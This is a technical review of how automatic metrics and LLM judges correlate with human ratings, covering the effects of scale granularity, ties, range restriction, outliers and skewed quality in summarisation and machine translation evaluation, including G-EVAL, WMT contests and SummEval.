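LLM judges often have the opposite problem to COMET and produce too many ties. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and found that one number, such as 3, usually dominated. The models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Many summaries of different quality therefore got the same score.

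Their solution uses the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model assigns to each possible score $s_i$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose the judge gives one summary a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the weighted scores are 4.3 and 3.7. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers estimated them by running it 20 times on each summary and counting how often each score came up.

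On the SummEval news summaries, weighting raised GPT-3.5's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, and GPT-4's from 0.502 to 0.514. But GPT-4's Kendall's tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the way tau treats ties. Tau-b ignores a pair of summaries that both the judge and the raters tie. If weighting breaks only the judge's tie, the pair adds to the denominator and lowers tau-b. A judge with coarser scores can therefore have a higher tau-b without being better at telling summaries apart.

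Weighting also helps when the goal is to pick the better of two replies. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the judge's single most likely score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 settings. When GPT-4o scored replies separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs. In those ties, the weighted average picked the reply that people preferred 72% of the time, so the probabilities held information that the whole-number score lost. Asking for a score from 1 to 99 raised GPT-4o's ties to 20% of pairs but cut Llama 3.1 8B's from 35% to 24%.

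Advice is mixed on whether a model acting as a judge should explain its ratings before giving them. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation*, found that asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings consistently raised their correlation with human ratings. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that reasoning before the score made weighted scores less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. After reasoning, the model puts nearly all its probability on one number, so weighting changes the score little. Both findings may be right, because Chiang and Lee measured agreement with ratings, while Wang, Zhang and Choi measured choices between two replies.

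Researchers still average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge model gives each one. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o rates how well a response fits human values from 0 to 100. If it gives 30 a probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, the score is 34.

### How many points should the scale have?

A longer scale reduces ties only if the judge or rater can use the extra points. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), the ELITR-Bench researchers had GPT-4 score answers from 1 to 10 and compared the scores with human ones. The ten points distinguished only three levels of quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. The scores therefore could not separate answers in the top half of the scale, where most scores fall if the outputs are mostly good.

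Other results favour longer scales. Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, had language models judge how relevant documents are to a search query. Ranking a list of documents usually works better than scoring them one at a time, but the gap shrank when the scoring scale had enough levels, and for many combinations of model and dataset it was no longer statistically significant. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, compared the scores that Llama 3.1 70B gave to pairs of replies with its direct choice between them. The two conflicted in 23% of cases on a 5-point scale, and in 15% with a finer scale and probability weighting. The judge became more consistent with itself, but this doesn't show that it agreed better with people.

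*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of human raters and LLM judges. Twelve graduate students and six language models rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, including news summaries (SummEval) and chatbot replies (MT-Bench). The table shows intraclass correlations, which fall when raters order items differently or use different parts of the scale. Human–LLM agreement compares the students' average ratings with the models'.

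| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the 12 students' average | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of one student | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Human–LLM agreement, all items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Human–LLM agreement, SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Human–LLM agreement, MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The second row is calculated from the first. People agreed almost as well on 0–100 as on 0–5. The 0–10 scale had the lowest agreement overall but the highest on MT-Bench. The paper recommends 0–5 as the scale with the strongest agreement overall, but the evidence is weak. With 150 items, the true value behind the measured agreement of 0.853 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.89, and each benchmark contributed only 25 items. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so the experiment compares ranges of numbers and doesn't show how many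 separate steps a scale should have.

The results also show that the scale can do little about a lack of variety in the outputs. The models' average scores were off by 8.5% of the 0–5 scale on MT-Bench and by 10.2% on STS-B, a test of how similar two sentences are. Yet agreement was much lower on MT-Bench, at 0.517 compared with 0.905 on STS-B. Range restriction would produce this pattern if the MT-Bench replies were much closer to one another in quality.

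### Sliders, rankings and marked errors

Other ways of collecting ratings can avoid ties at the top, but raters agree more with some methods than others. Fomicheva and Specia describe how translation researchers' annual contest moved from 1 to 5 ratings, to ranking up to five translations, to scores from 1 to 100.

A slider or another continuous scale makes exact ties rare. Li and colleagues cite work by Novikova (2018) and van der Lee (2019) in which continuous or fine-grained scales gave more consistent human ratings than coarse or yes-or-no ones. But good outputs still crowd together on a slider. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* notes that current systems' translations often average 80 to 90 out of 100. Turning ties into small differences raises the limit on a metric's correlation with human ratings, but the metric gets no real benefit if those differences are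 mostly noise.

Magnitude estimation has no maximum score. Raters can use any number to show how much better or worse an output is than a fixed reference output, so they can always rate an excellent output above a good one. But raters differ in the numbers they choose, so researchers have to rescale each person's ratings before combining them.

Ranking makes people order outputs that are all good, and they may not agree on the order. In data used by Liu and colleagues, annotators who compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5 had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Novikova and colleagues objected to forced choices because two sentences can be equally valid.

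Marking errors separates outputs with small flaws from outputs with none, but it gives every error-free output the same score. According to Deutsch and colleagues, experts' error scores are more reliable than crowd workers' scores from 0 to 100. That comparison changes both the method and the raters, and trained translators might also do better than crowd workers on the 0-to-100 scale. Marking errors is also much more expensive, because it needs trained linguists.

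The choice of human rating scale may affect the size of the correlation more than the ranking of metrics. Fomicheva and Specia compared metrics against several types of human judgement of translations and found that the differences in accuracy between metrics persisted across these types.

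## Is the trouble confined to good outputs?

Studies disagree about whether metrics fail mainly on good outputs. In the 2017 restaurant and hotel study, word-based metrics matched human ratings of informativeness better for bad sentences than for the rest. Two years later, translation researchers found the opposite. Two groups working on summaries also disagree about whether metrics behave differently on highly rated summaries.

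The trouble is not confined to good outputs. Metrics look weak within almost any narrow range of quality, and they make real mistakes on both the best and the worst outputs, for different reasons. Much of the disagreement among studies comes from how they sorted their outputs and what they compared the metrics with.

### Summaries made to score well

For years, researchers tested summarisation metrics against the same human ratings, from the 2008 and 2009 contests of the Text Analysis Conference (TAC). Later systems wrote better summaries than most contest entries, so researchers were scoring good summaries with metrics they had chosen using mediocre ones. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) asked whether the metrics would still agree with one another on better summaries.

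Peyrard produced the summaries with a genetic algorithm, which builds many candidates from the source articles' sentences, keeps those that score highest on a chosen metric, recombines them and repeats. Running it separately for five metrics gave about 1,763 different summaries per topic, with scores ranging from the level of random summaries to nearly the best possible. The top group contained the 102 summaries per topic that beat LexRank, a common baseline, on at least one metric.

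The five metrics were ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs; ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order; ROUGE-WE, a version of ROUGE that uses word vectors; JS-2, which compares how often each word pair occurs; and S3, which is trained on human annotations. The table shows Kendall's tau between some of them.

| Pair of metrics | Whole range | Contest summaries | Top group |
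|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 and JS-2 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| ROUGE-2 and S3 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-WE | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L | 0.71 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| ROUGE-L and JS-2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | −0.27 |

Peyrard concluded that the metrics agree with one another on summaries of average quality but disagree strongly on good ones, so a researcher can't use several metrics together to determine which good summaries are better.

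A narrower range of quality could have produced the same drop. Peyrard rejected this explanation because the top group covers more of the full range of scores than the contest summaries do (38% against 35%) and has more summaries per topic (102 against 50). But a correlation depends on how widely the scores are spread within the range. If most of the top summaries score close together, their correlation will be low even though a few reach the maximum.

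The rule for choosing the top group also pushes the correlations down. Suppose two metrics are completely unrelated, and half of all summaries pass the cutoff on each. Discarding the summaries that fail on both leaves three equal groups: those that pass on both metrics, those that pass only on the first and those that pass only on the second. The two metrics always rank a summary from the second group and one from the third in opposite orders. Such pairs make up two ninths of the total, and the other pairs agree as often as they disagree, so tau is −0.22. Peyrard's metrics were related, which weakens this effect, but the cutoff kept only about 6% of the summaries, which strengthens it. Some of the negative values in the table may therefore come from the selection rule.

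### The same test with equal bins

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment with Peyrard's code and data. Their six metrics were ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L, JS-2, BERTScore and MoverScore. Besides the TAC topics, they also used nearly 11,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories, and generated about 419 summaries for each article.

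They averaged each summary's scores on the six metrics and divided the range of averages into three bins of equal width. When they removed the low bin and then the middle one, agreement fell at each step, as Peyrard had found. But each step also narrowed the range of scores. When they looked at each bin separately, the metrics disagreed in all three. The figures below are averages over all 15 pairs of metrics, calculated from their results.

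| Average Kendall's tau between metrics | Whole range | Low bin | Middle bin | Top bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

On TAC, the data Peyrard used, the top bin did not have the lowest agreement for any pair of metrics. On CNN/DailyMail, it had the lowest agreement for eight of the 15 pairs, most clearly for pairs that included JS-2 or MoverScore. Bhandari and colleagues saw no clear trend across the bins and attributed the low agreement to the width of the range. The TAC results support this explanation, but on CNN/DailyMail, agreement in the top bin may be slightly lower than the width of the range explains.

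Two details of their method affect the exact values. They counted only statistically significant tau values, which drops many weak correlations and probably makes agreement in the narrow bins look better than it was. Sorting by average score makes agreement look worse. If two unrelated metrics each have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, Pearson's r is −0.50 among the summaries in the top third of the range of averages, because a summary with a low score on one metric needs a high score on the other to reach that third. With six metrics in the average, the effect on any one pair is smaller.

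The result depends heavily on which summaries are chosen. The tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was −0.19 in Peyrard's top group but 0.49 in the top bin that Bhandari and colleagues drew from the same pool of TAC summaries.

Peyrard had a further measure, which takes one summary and counts how many others beat it on every metric (F) and how many beat it on at least one (N). The ratio F/N falls as the summary gets better, which Peyrard interpreted as growing disagreement among the metrics. But the ratio falls for any set of metrics. Suppose two metrics give random, unrelated scores, and a summary beats a share $u$ of the others on each. Then

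$$\frac{F}{N} = \frac{(1-u)^2}{1-u^2} = \frac{1-u}{1+u}$$

The ratio is 0.67 for a summary that beats 20% of the others, 0.33 for one that beats half and 0.11 for one that beats 80%. Bhandari and colleagues confirmed this when they replaced the real scores with random numbers and found the same downward trend. When they reversed the measure to count worse summaries instead of better ones, the trend reversed too. So F/N isn't evidence that metrics disagree more about good summaries.

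They also found that metrics agreed more when the reference reused the article's wording than when it paraphrased the article.

### What agreement between metrics can prove

Neither of these studies compared metrics with human judgments of the generated summaries, and two metrics can agree closely while both are wrong. On the contest summaries, ROUGE-2 and JS-2 agreed with each other at 0.89 but with people's overall ratings at only about 0.38 or 0.39. Both metrics count word pairs, so they make many of the same mistakes.

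Disagreement between metrics proves more, since two metrics that order a pair of summaries differently can't both be right. A tau of −0.19 means that ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L put about 41% of pairs in the same order and 59% in opposite orders. At best, people would agree with both metrics on the 41% and with one of the two on the rest, and the two metrics' taus with people would average 0.41. The average on the contest summaries was 0.37, so the disagreement at the top shows that the metrics can't both be excellent there, but not that either got worse.

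Peyrard cites one earlier study that did use human judgements, in which Rankel and colleagues (2013) found that ROUGE's correlation with those judgements fell when they looked only at the best systems. Restricting a test to the best systems also narrows the range of scores, so this result has the same problem as the others. Both summarisation studies end with a call for human ratings, and Peyrard asked specifically for ratings of high-scoring summaries.

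### Translations: better agreement on the good half

Fomicheva and Specia did compare metrics with human scores. Besides the four quality groups described earlier, they split their 3,360 translations at the median human score into two halves of 1,680. All 20 metrics correlated better with human scores in the upper half. The researchers then removed the translations that match the reference word for word. The last column of the table shows each metric's overall correlation after adjustment with the range-restriction formula. This adjustment assumes that the human scores follow a bell curve, so each half has 0.60 times the full standard deviation.

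| Pearson's r | All | Lower half | Upper half | Upper half, no exact matches | Expected in either half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Word error rate | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Meteor | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| chrF3 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| DPMFcomb | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Word error rate counts the word changes needed to turn the output into the reference, and DPMFcomb combines many metrics with a grammatical analysis. With the exact matches removed, most of the metrics do about as well on the upper half as expected given the narrower range. All the metrics do worse than that on the lower half, and BLEU and word error rate do much worse. So in these data, the weakness that the narrower range doesn't explain is in the lower half. For chrF3 and three other metrics, the gap between the halves was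 no longer statistically significant without the exact matches.

Fomicheva and Specia explain this by the number of matching words. A bad translation shares few words with the reference, so its score mostly reflects that it is different, not how bad it is. One of their examples reads "And Washington also angry", where the reference says that people are angry at Washington. Another leaves several Turkish words untranslated and makes no sense. People rated the second much lower (−0.78 against −0.35 on a standardised scale), but BLEU scored them nearly the same, at 0.05 and 0.07. The best metrics on the lower half were Meteor, which accepts synonyms, and chrF and BEER, which match parts of words. All three can detect some similarity where BLEU detects almost none.

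The correlation within each half of the data depends on how widely the scores in that half are spread. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether markets become more closely linked in a crisis, because prices also swing more widely then.

To avoid this, they used local Gaussian correlation, a measure that the statisticians Tjøstheim and Hufthammer designed for the finance problem. It works in four steps:

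1. Plot every translation by its metric score and its human score, and choose a point on the plot.
2. Give each translation a weight that shrinks with its distance from that point. The neighbourhood is roughly one standard deviation wide.
3. Fit a two-dimensional bell curve to the density of translations in that neighbourhood. The curve has five parameters: two means, two standard deviations and a correlation.
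4. Record the correlation, move to another point and repeat.

If all the data follow a single bell curve, the local correlation at every point equals the correlation of the whole set, however small the neighbourhood. A difference between regions therefore reflects a change in the relation between metric and human scores, not just a narrower range. For every metric plotted, the local correlation was higher among better translations, though less clearly for chrF and BEER. Each metric has its own colour scale, so the plots show the direction of the change better than its size. Exact matches may contribute to the higher correlation, because they cluster at the top.

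A test that didn't use correlation gave a similar answer. Professional translators had graded 2,000 German-to-English sentences from 1 (near perfect) to 4 (needs retranslating). For each grade, Fomicheva and Specia measured how much the distribution of a metric's scores overlapped with those of the other grades, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). BLEU's average overlap was 0.58 for the best grade and 0.67 for the worst. Every metric they tested had more overlap for the worst grade than for the best. The number of sentences in each grade doesn't directly change this measure, so it is less affected by skew than a correlation is. But few sentences got the worst grade, so that estimate is less certain.

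Human raters were also less consistent on bad translations. When different people scored the same translation from 0 to 100, their scores had an average standard deviation of 27.8 for translations averaging below 50 and 21.1 for the others. Two judges differed by an average of 34 points on the bad translations and 24 on the others. When the same judge scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by an average of 18 points on the bad translations and 12 on the others. Averaging 15 ratings reduces the standard error to about 7 points for the bad translations and 5 for the others, so rater noise probably explains only part of the metrics' difficulty with bad translations.

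The kind of error may matter more than the overall level of quality. On 20,738 English sentences that two systems had translated into Latvian, people slightly preferred the older statistical system to the neural one. But metrics correlated better with human ratings of the neural system's output. For chrF3, the correlation was 0.48 for the neural system and 0.40 for the statistical one. Mistranslated words made up 21% of the neural system's errors and 8% of the statistical system's, which had more trouble with word order. Comparing a translation with a reference detects a wrong word more easily than a clumsy sentence. If good and bad outputs in a test differ in their typical errors, a metric may agree better with human ratings on one group for that reason alone.

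### Whole systems and the effect of outliers

At system level, the trouble at first seemed confined to good outputs. In the 2019 metrics contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, correlations with human scores over all the translation systems were often around 0.9. But when the organisers kept only the best systems, the correlation fell for seven of the 18 language pairs, and with four systems left it was near zero or negative.

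Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, tested whether high system quality caused the fall in correlation between metrics and human ratings. If it did, the fall should be sharpest for the four language pairs where the best systems came close to human translators. The correlation fell for German to English and English to German, but it stayed the same for English to Russian and rose for English to Chinese. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

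They then replaced the shrinking set of top systems with a rolling window. They sorted the systems by human score and calculated the correlation over four at a time, moving up one system at a time from the worst four to the best four, then repeated this with windows of eight. Because the window size was fixed in each pass, changes in sample size couldn't produce a trend. The correlation varied without any steady relation to quality. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation on the top four was −1. ESIM, a trained metric, did the reverse.

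With only four points, chance alone would produce this. If a metric and the human scores are unrelated and both follow bell curves, every value of Pearson's r from −1 to 1 is equally likely in a sample of four. Mathur and colleagues concluded that the contests, which typically had 10 to 15 systems per language pair, provided too little data to show whether metrics get worse as systems get better.

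They found a clearer problem with outliers, since one very bad system can inflate the correlation. To find such systems, they measured each system's distance from the median human score in units that an outlier can't inflate. For human scores $s$, the median absolute deviation and the adjusted score are

$$\text{MAD} = 1.483 \times \text{median}\,|s-\text{median}(s)|, \qquad z = \frac{s-\text{median}(s)}{\text{MAD}}$$

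Multiplying the MAD by 1.483 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. They discarded any system with $z$ above 2.5 or below −2.5.

Suppose seven systems score 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.15 and −0.90. The median is 0.20, the median distance from it is 0.05 and the MAD is 0.074. The worst system gets $z = -14.8$ and the best gets 1.35, so the rule removes only the worst. The ordinary method, which uses the mean and standard deviation, gives the worst system −2.4 and keeps it, because the outlier itself lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

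The English to German contest had 22 systems, and two were outliers.

| Pearson's r, English to German | All 22 systems | Without 2 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-1 uses word vectors to compare a translation with the reference, and YiSi-2 compares it directly with the source text. YiSi-2 looks nearly as good as the other metrics when all 22 systems are included, but its scores are unrelated to human judgement once the two outliers are removed. The outliers also hid a gap between BLEU and the newer metrics.

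Outliers can also lower a good metric's correlation with human ratings. Most metrics scored one bad Gujarati-to-English system too high, and removing that system raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because that would hide the metrics' mistake. For Lithuanian to English, removing the outlier barely changed BLEU's correlation (0.96 to 0.97).

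When removing the weak systems lowers a correlation, the original figure may have been too high. This is range restriction at the system level, where it is more severe because one or two systems can account for most of the range.

### The WMT contests since 2024

Later contests tested metrics on much stronger translators, including large language models. In the 2024 contest, the organisers had people rate only the systems that baseline metrics had scored highest. They still found one outlier, MSLC, and removed it from the correlations. They also stopped using Pearson's correlation, because people mostly use metrics to rank systems or translations and rarely to estimate an absolute score (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*).

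At the system level, they used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, they calculated one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores, then scored the metric as 1 minus the difference between them. A metric that clearly separates two systems (p = 0.01) when the human ratings don't (p = 0.50) scores 0.51 for that pair. For single segments, mostly paragraphs, they used the pairwise accuracy with tie calibration described earlier.

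One entrant was designed to predict quality from the source text alone. It gives all translations of a text the same score, so its pairwise accuracy should equal the share of pairs that human raters scored as ties.

| 2024 contest | English to German | English to Spanish | Japanese to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median system's error score | 2.20 | 0.55 | 2.10 |
| Segment accuracy: blind program | 0.429 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
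| Segment accuracy: BLEU | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| Segment accuracy: best metric | 0.542 | 0.689 | 0.561 |
| System accuracy: BLEU | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 |
| System accuracy: best metric | 0.905 | 0.838 | 0.911 |

The typical Spanish translation had almost no errors. On Spanish segments, the best metric beat the blind program by less than one percentage point, compared with 11 and 13 points for the other two language pairs. At system level, the best metric still did well on Spanish, because small differences add up over many segments. The Spanish result is the clearest recent case of trouble with good outputs, but 68% of pairs were tied, which left few on which a metric could be tested. The result therefore can't show whether the metrics would misorder good translations that people could tell apart.

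In 2025 the organisers changed the test. They used a program to choose source texts that were hard to translate, included around 20 systems per language pair and covered 16 pairs of widely varying quality. For 14 of these pairs, raters marked errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100, which produces few ties. The blind program's segment accuracy fell to 0.193. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report these averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

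| 2025 contest | Segment accuracy | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| MetricX-25 with reference | 0.539 | 0.727 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.352 | 0.833 |

The old metrics led on single segments, ahead of trained metrics that had beaten them the year before. LLM judges led at system level but did poorly on segments. If metrics failed only on good outputs, a harder test with a wider range should have helped the trained metrics at least as much as the old ones. Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising. They suggested that the difficult texts, the fewer and longer segments, and the wider variety of languages might explain it, and said more analysis was needed. Changing the system-level measure made almost no difference.

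Two features of the test may also have contributed. The organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs that the systems translated most differently, as measured by chrF, which may have favoured metrics that compare characters and words. The fine-grained human scores may have hurt judges that often repeat the same score. In 2024, when people gave equal scores to between 43% and 68% of the pairs, GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge, was among the better metrics on segments. The models behind the 2025 judges are now more than a year old, and stronger ones may do better.

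Some of the trained metrics' poor results came from translation systems that had been optimised for the metrics, for example by choosing whichever translation a metric rated highest. When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system-level results without these systems, COMET-22's accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely moved (0.789 to 0.786). Peyrard's genetic algorithm optimised summaries for each metric in a similar way. An output optimised for one metric can score at the top of that metric's range without being better, and this produces disagreement at the top that has little to do with how metrics treat outputs that are actually good.

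Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every translation system in the 2026 contest, with no prior selection by automatic metrics. Choosing systems by metric score narrows the range and may exclude good systems that the metrics underrate. WMT (2026) also made error detection the first task for automatic evaluators, an approach that Fomicheva and Specia had recommended to remedy the metrics' weakness on bad translations. The reference list of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models, gives the report on the 2026 evaluation contest the subtitle "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

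### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Outputs | How it sorted them | What it compared metrics with | Where metrics did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novikova and colleagues | Restaurant and hotel sentences | Human rating, 1–2 against 3–6 | People | Bad outputs, except on quality |
| Peyrard | Summaries | Metric scores | Other metrics | Average outputs |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Summaries | Average metric score, three equal widths | Other metrics | No steady difference |
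| Fomicheva and Specia | Translations from 2016 | Human score, two equal halves | People | Good outputs |
| *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* | Recent translations | No major errors, against the full set | People | Full set |

The two summarisation studies have no human ratings, so they can't be used to measure how accurate metrics are on good outputs. Of the other three studies, the two on translation seem to conflict, but "good" means something different in each. Fomicheva and Specia's upper half is the better half of the output in a 2016 contest, and they warn that their quality levels are relative. It probably ranges from passable to perfect translations, which their raters' averaged 100-point scores could tell apart. The later study's high-quality group contains only translations without major errors, many of which have no errors at all and are therefore tied.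 A metric can be good at telling passable translations from excellent ones but unable to tell excellent ones from perfect ones.

The two studies' results for bad outputs probably differ because the outputs failed in different ways. In the restaurant and hotel data, an uninformative sentence usually leaves out facts, and each missing fact lowers its overlap with the reference. Bad translations from 2016 were often garbled throughout, and once almost nothing matches the reference, the score can barely fall further. A difference in metrics is a less likely cause, because the two studies used similar overlap metrics. Within the translation study, though, the choice of metric made a large difference. With exact matches excluded, the correlation for word error rate was 0.30 higher on the upper half than on the lower half, while the correlation for chrF3 was only 0.02 higher.

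Exact matches account for part of the advantage on good translations. For BLEU, removing them cut the gap between the halves from 0.30 to 0.20. Exact matches may matter less in the restaurant and hotel data, where a sentence that copies a reference can still get a low rating because some references contain mistakes.

The same data can give opposite results depending on how a study bins the outputs. If each bin holds half of the outputs and the ratings are skewed, the upper bin covers a very narrow range of ratings. Bins of equal width avoid this, but the lower ones may hold only a handful of outputs. In the restaurant and hotel study, the metrics tracked informativeness better in the group with the narrower range, so their weakness on better sentences is probably real. In the translation results, the weakness on the lower half is probably real too, since most metrics did much worse there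 than the narrower range would explain.

The 2017 explanation, that metrics work on bad outputs and fail on good ones, therefore holds only for some tasks. It fits best where bad outputs leave out content and good ones differ mainly in wording, but it fits badly where bad outputs are so garbled that they share almost nothing with the reference. Strong systems now produce few garbled outputs, so a metric's weakness on them is easy to miss in a modern test set. That weakness matters most to anyone who relies on the metric to catch rare failures.

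## What does skew do to the evaluation of summarisation systems?

Researchers have tested summarisation metrics on contest entries from 2008 and 2009, then on neural systems from about 2017 to 2020, and then on large language models. The summaries got better each time, and the metrics that looked best changed. Skewed ratings explain part of this change, but the test sets also differ in their articles, references and raters, and those differences sometimes matter more.

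### What the test sets contain

In the TAC 2008 and 2009 sets, each contest entry summarises a group of news articles, and each group has several reference summaries. At least 50 systems took part in 2009.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, built a newer set, REALSumm, from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. It covers 25 systems, of which 11 are extractive (they copy sentences from the article) and 14 are abstractive (they write their own). The researchers split each reference summary into short facts, about 10.5 on average, and four crowd workers marked which facts a reader could infer from each system's summary. A summary's score is the share of facts it contains.

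On this scale, even a fluent summary can score well below the maximum. In the paper's example, the system BART wrote a fluent summary of a football match, and workers found only 7 of the reference's 13 facts in it. But this score measures how much of one particular reference a summary covers, and ROUGE measures nearly the same thing, so the set favours ROUGE.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) uses ratings instead. It covers the outputs of 16 systems on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The first three rows below show how the experts' average ratings vary over the 17 system versions in the paper's results. The other rows show the system-level Kendall's tau between those averages and four automatic scores.

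| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest system average | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| Median system average | 3.44 | 4.91 | 4.81 | 3.82 |
| Highest system average | 4.18 | 4.99 | 4.94 | 4.27 |
| Tau, ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Tau, ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Tau, MoverScore | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Tau, length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

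Ratings for consistency and fluency are heavily skewed. On consistency, 12 of the 17 versions average between 4.82 and 4.99, and two weak systems account for 78% of the variance between systems. Yet ROUGE does best on consistency and fluency, where it should do worst if skew were the main influence on its correlations with human ratings.

The last row suggests that copying is the reason. A system that copies long passages from the article rarely gets a fact wrong, and the four extractive versions average 4.97 or more on consistency. The length of the copied passages predicts consistency nearly as well as ROUGE-3 does, although it doesn't measure whether a claim is true. Fabbri and colleagues also suspect that copying helped the word-overlap metrics. They add that the experts agreed more on consistency and fluency than on the other two criteria, which would also raise the correlations. ROUGE's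 high correlation with consistency may not carry over to systems that paraphrase.

### How the ranking of metrics changed

Bhandari and colleagues compared eight metrics on the two TAC sets and on REALSumm. MoverScore and JS-2 were the best on TAC. On REALSumm, ROUGE-2 was significantly better than all the others, both for the abstractive systems and for all 25 systems together. MoverScore and JS-2 correlated with human scores at only about 0.1 for the extractive systems.

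Better summaries are only one possible cause. REALSumm also uses single articles instead of groups of articles, one reference summary instead of several, and a human score that resembles ROUGE. Results also differ between the two TAC sets, which are only a year apart. Most metrics correlated highly with human scores on the 2008 set, but many did much worse on the 2009 set, especially those in the ROUGE family.

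The researchers also measured the correlation between metrics and human ratings on only the systems people rated best, removing more of the weaker ones each time. On TAC 2008 and on all the REALSumm systems together, the correlation fell and eventually became negative. On TAC 2009, ROUGE-2's correlation was negative whenever fewer than 50 systems remained, so any agreement it had across all the systems came from including the weakest ones. Range restriction would produce a fall like this. But ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated with human ratings on the abstractive REALSumm systems however few remained, and several metrics improved on the extractive ones. The researchers ran no significance tests here because there were so few systems.

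The extractive systems also reverse the usual pattern of higher correlations at system level than per input. MoverScore's correlation was 0.05 at system level and 0.74 per input. A likely explanation is that the 11 systems copy sentences from the same articles, so their averages fall in a narrow range, while their summaries of any one article can vary widely. The raters also agreed less on extractive summaries (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57) than on abstractive ones (0.72).

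### Comparing systems that are close together

Researchers usually use a metric to decide whether a new system beats a slightly older one. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that the average claimed improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then computed Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores differ by that much or less.

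| Kendall's tau with human ratings | All pairs of systems | Pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |

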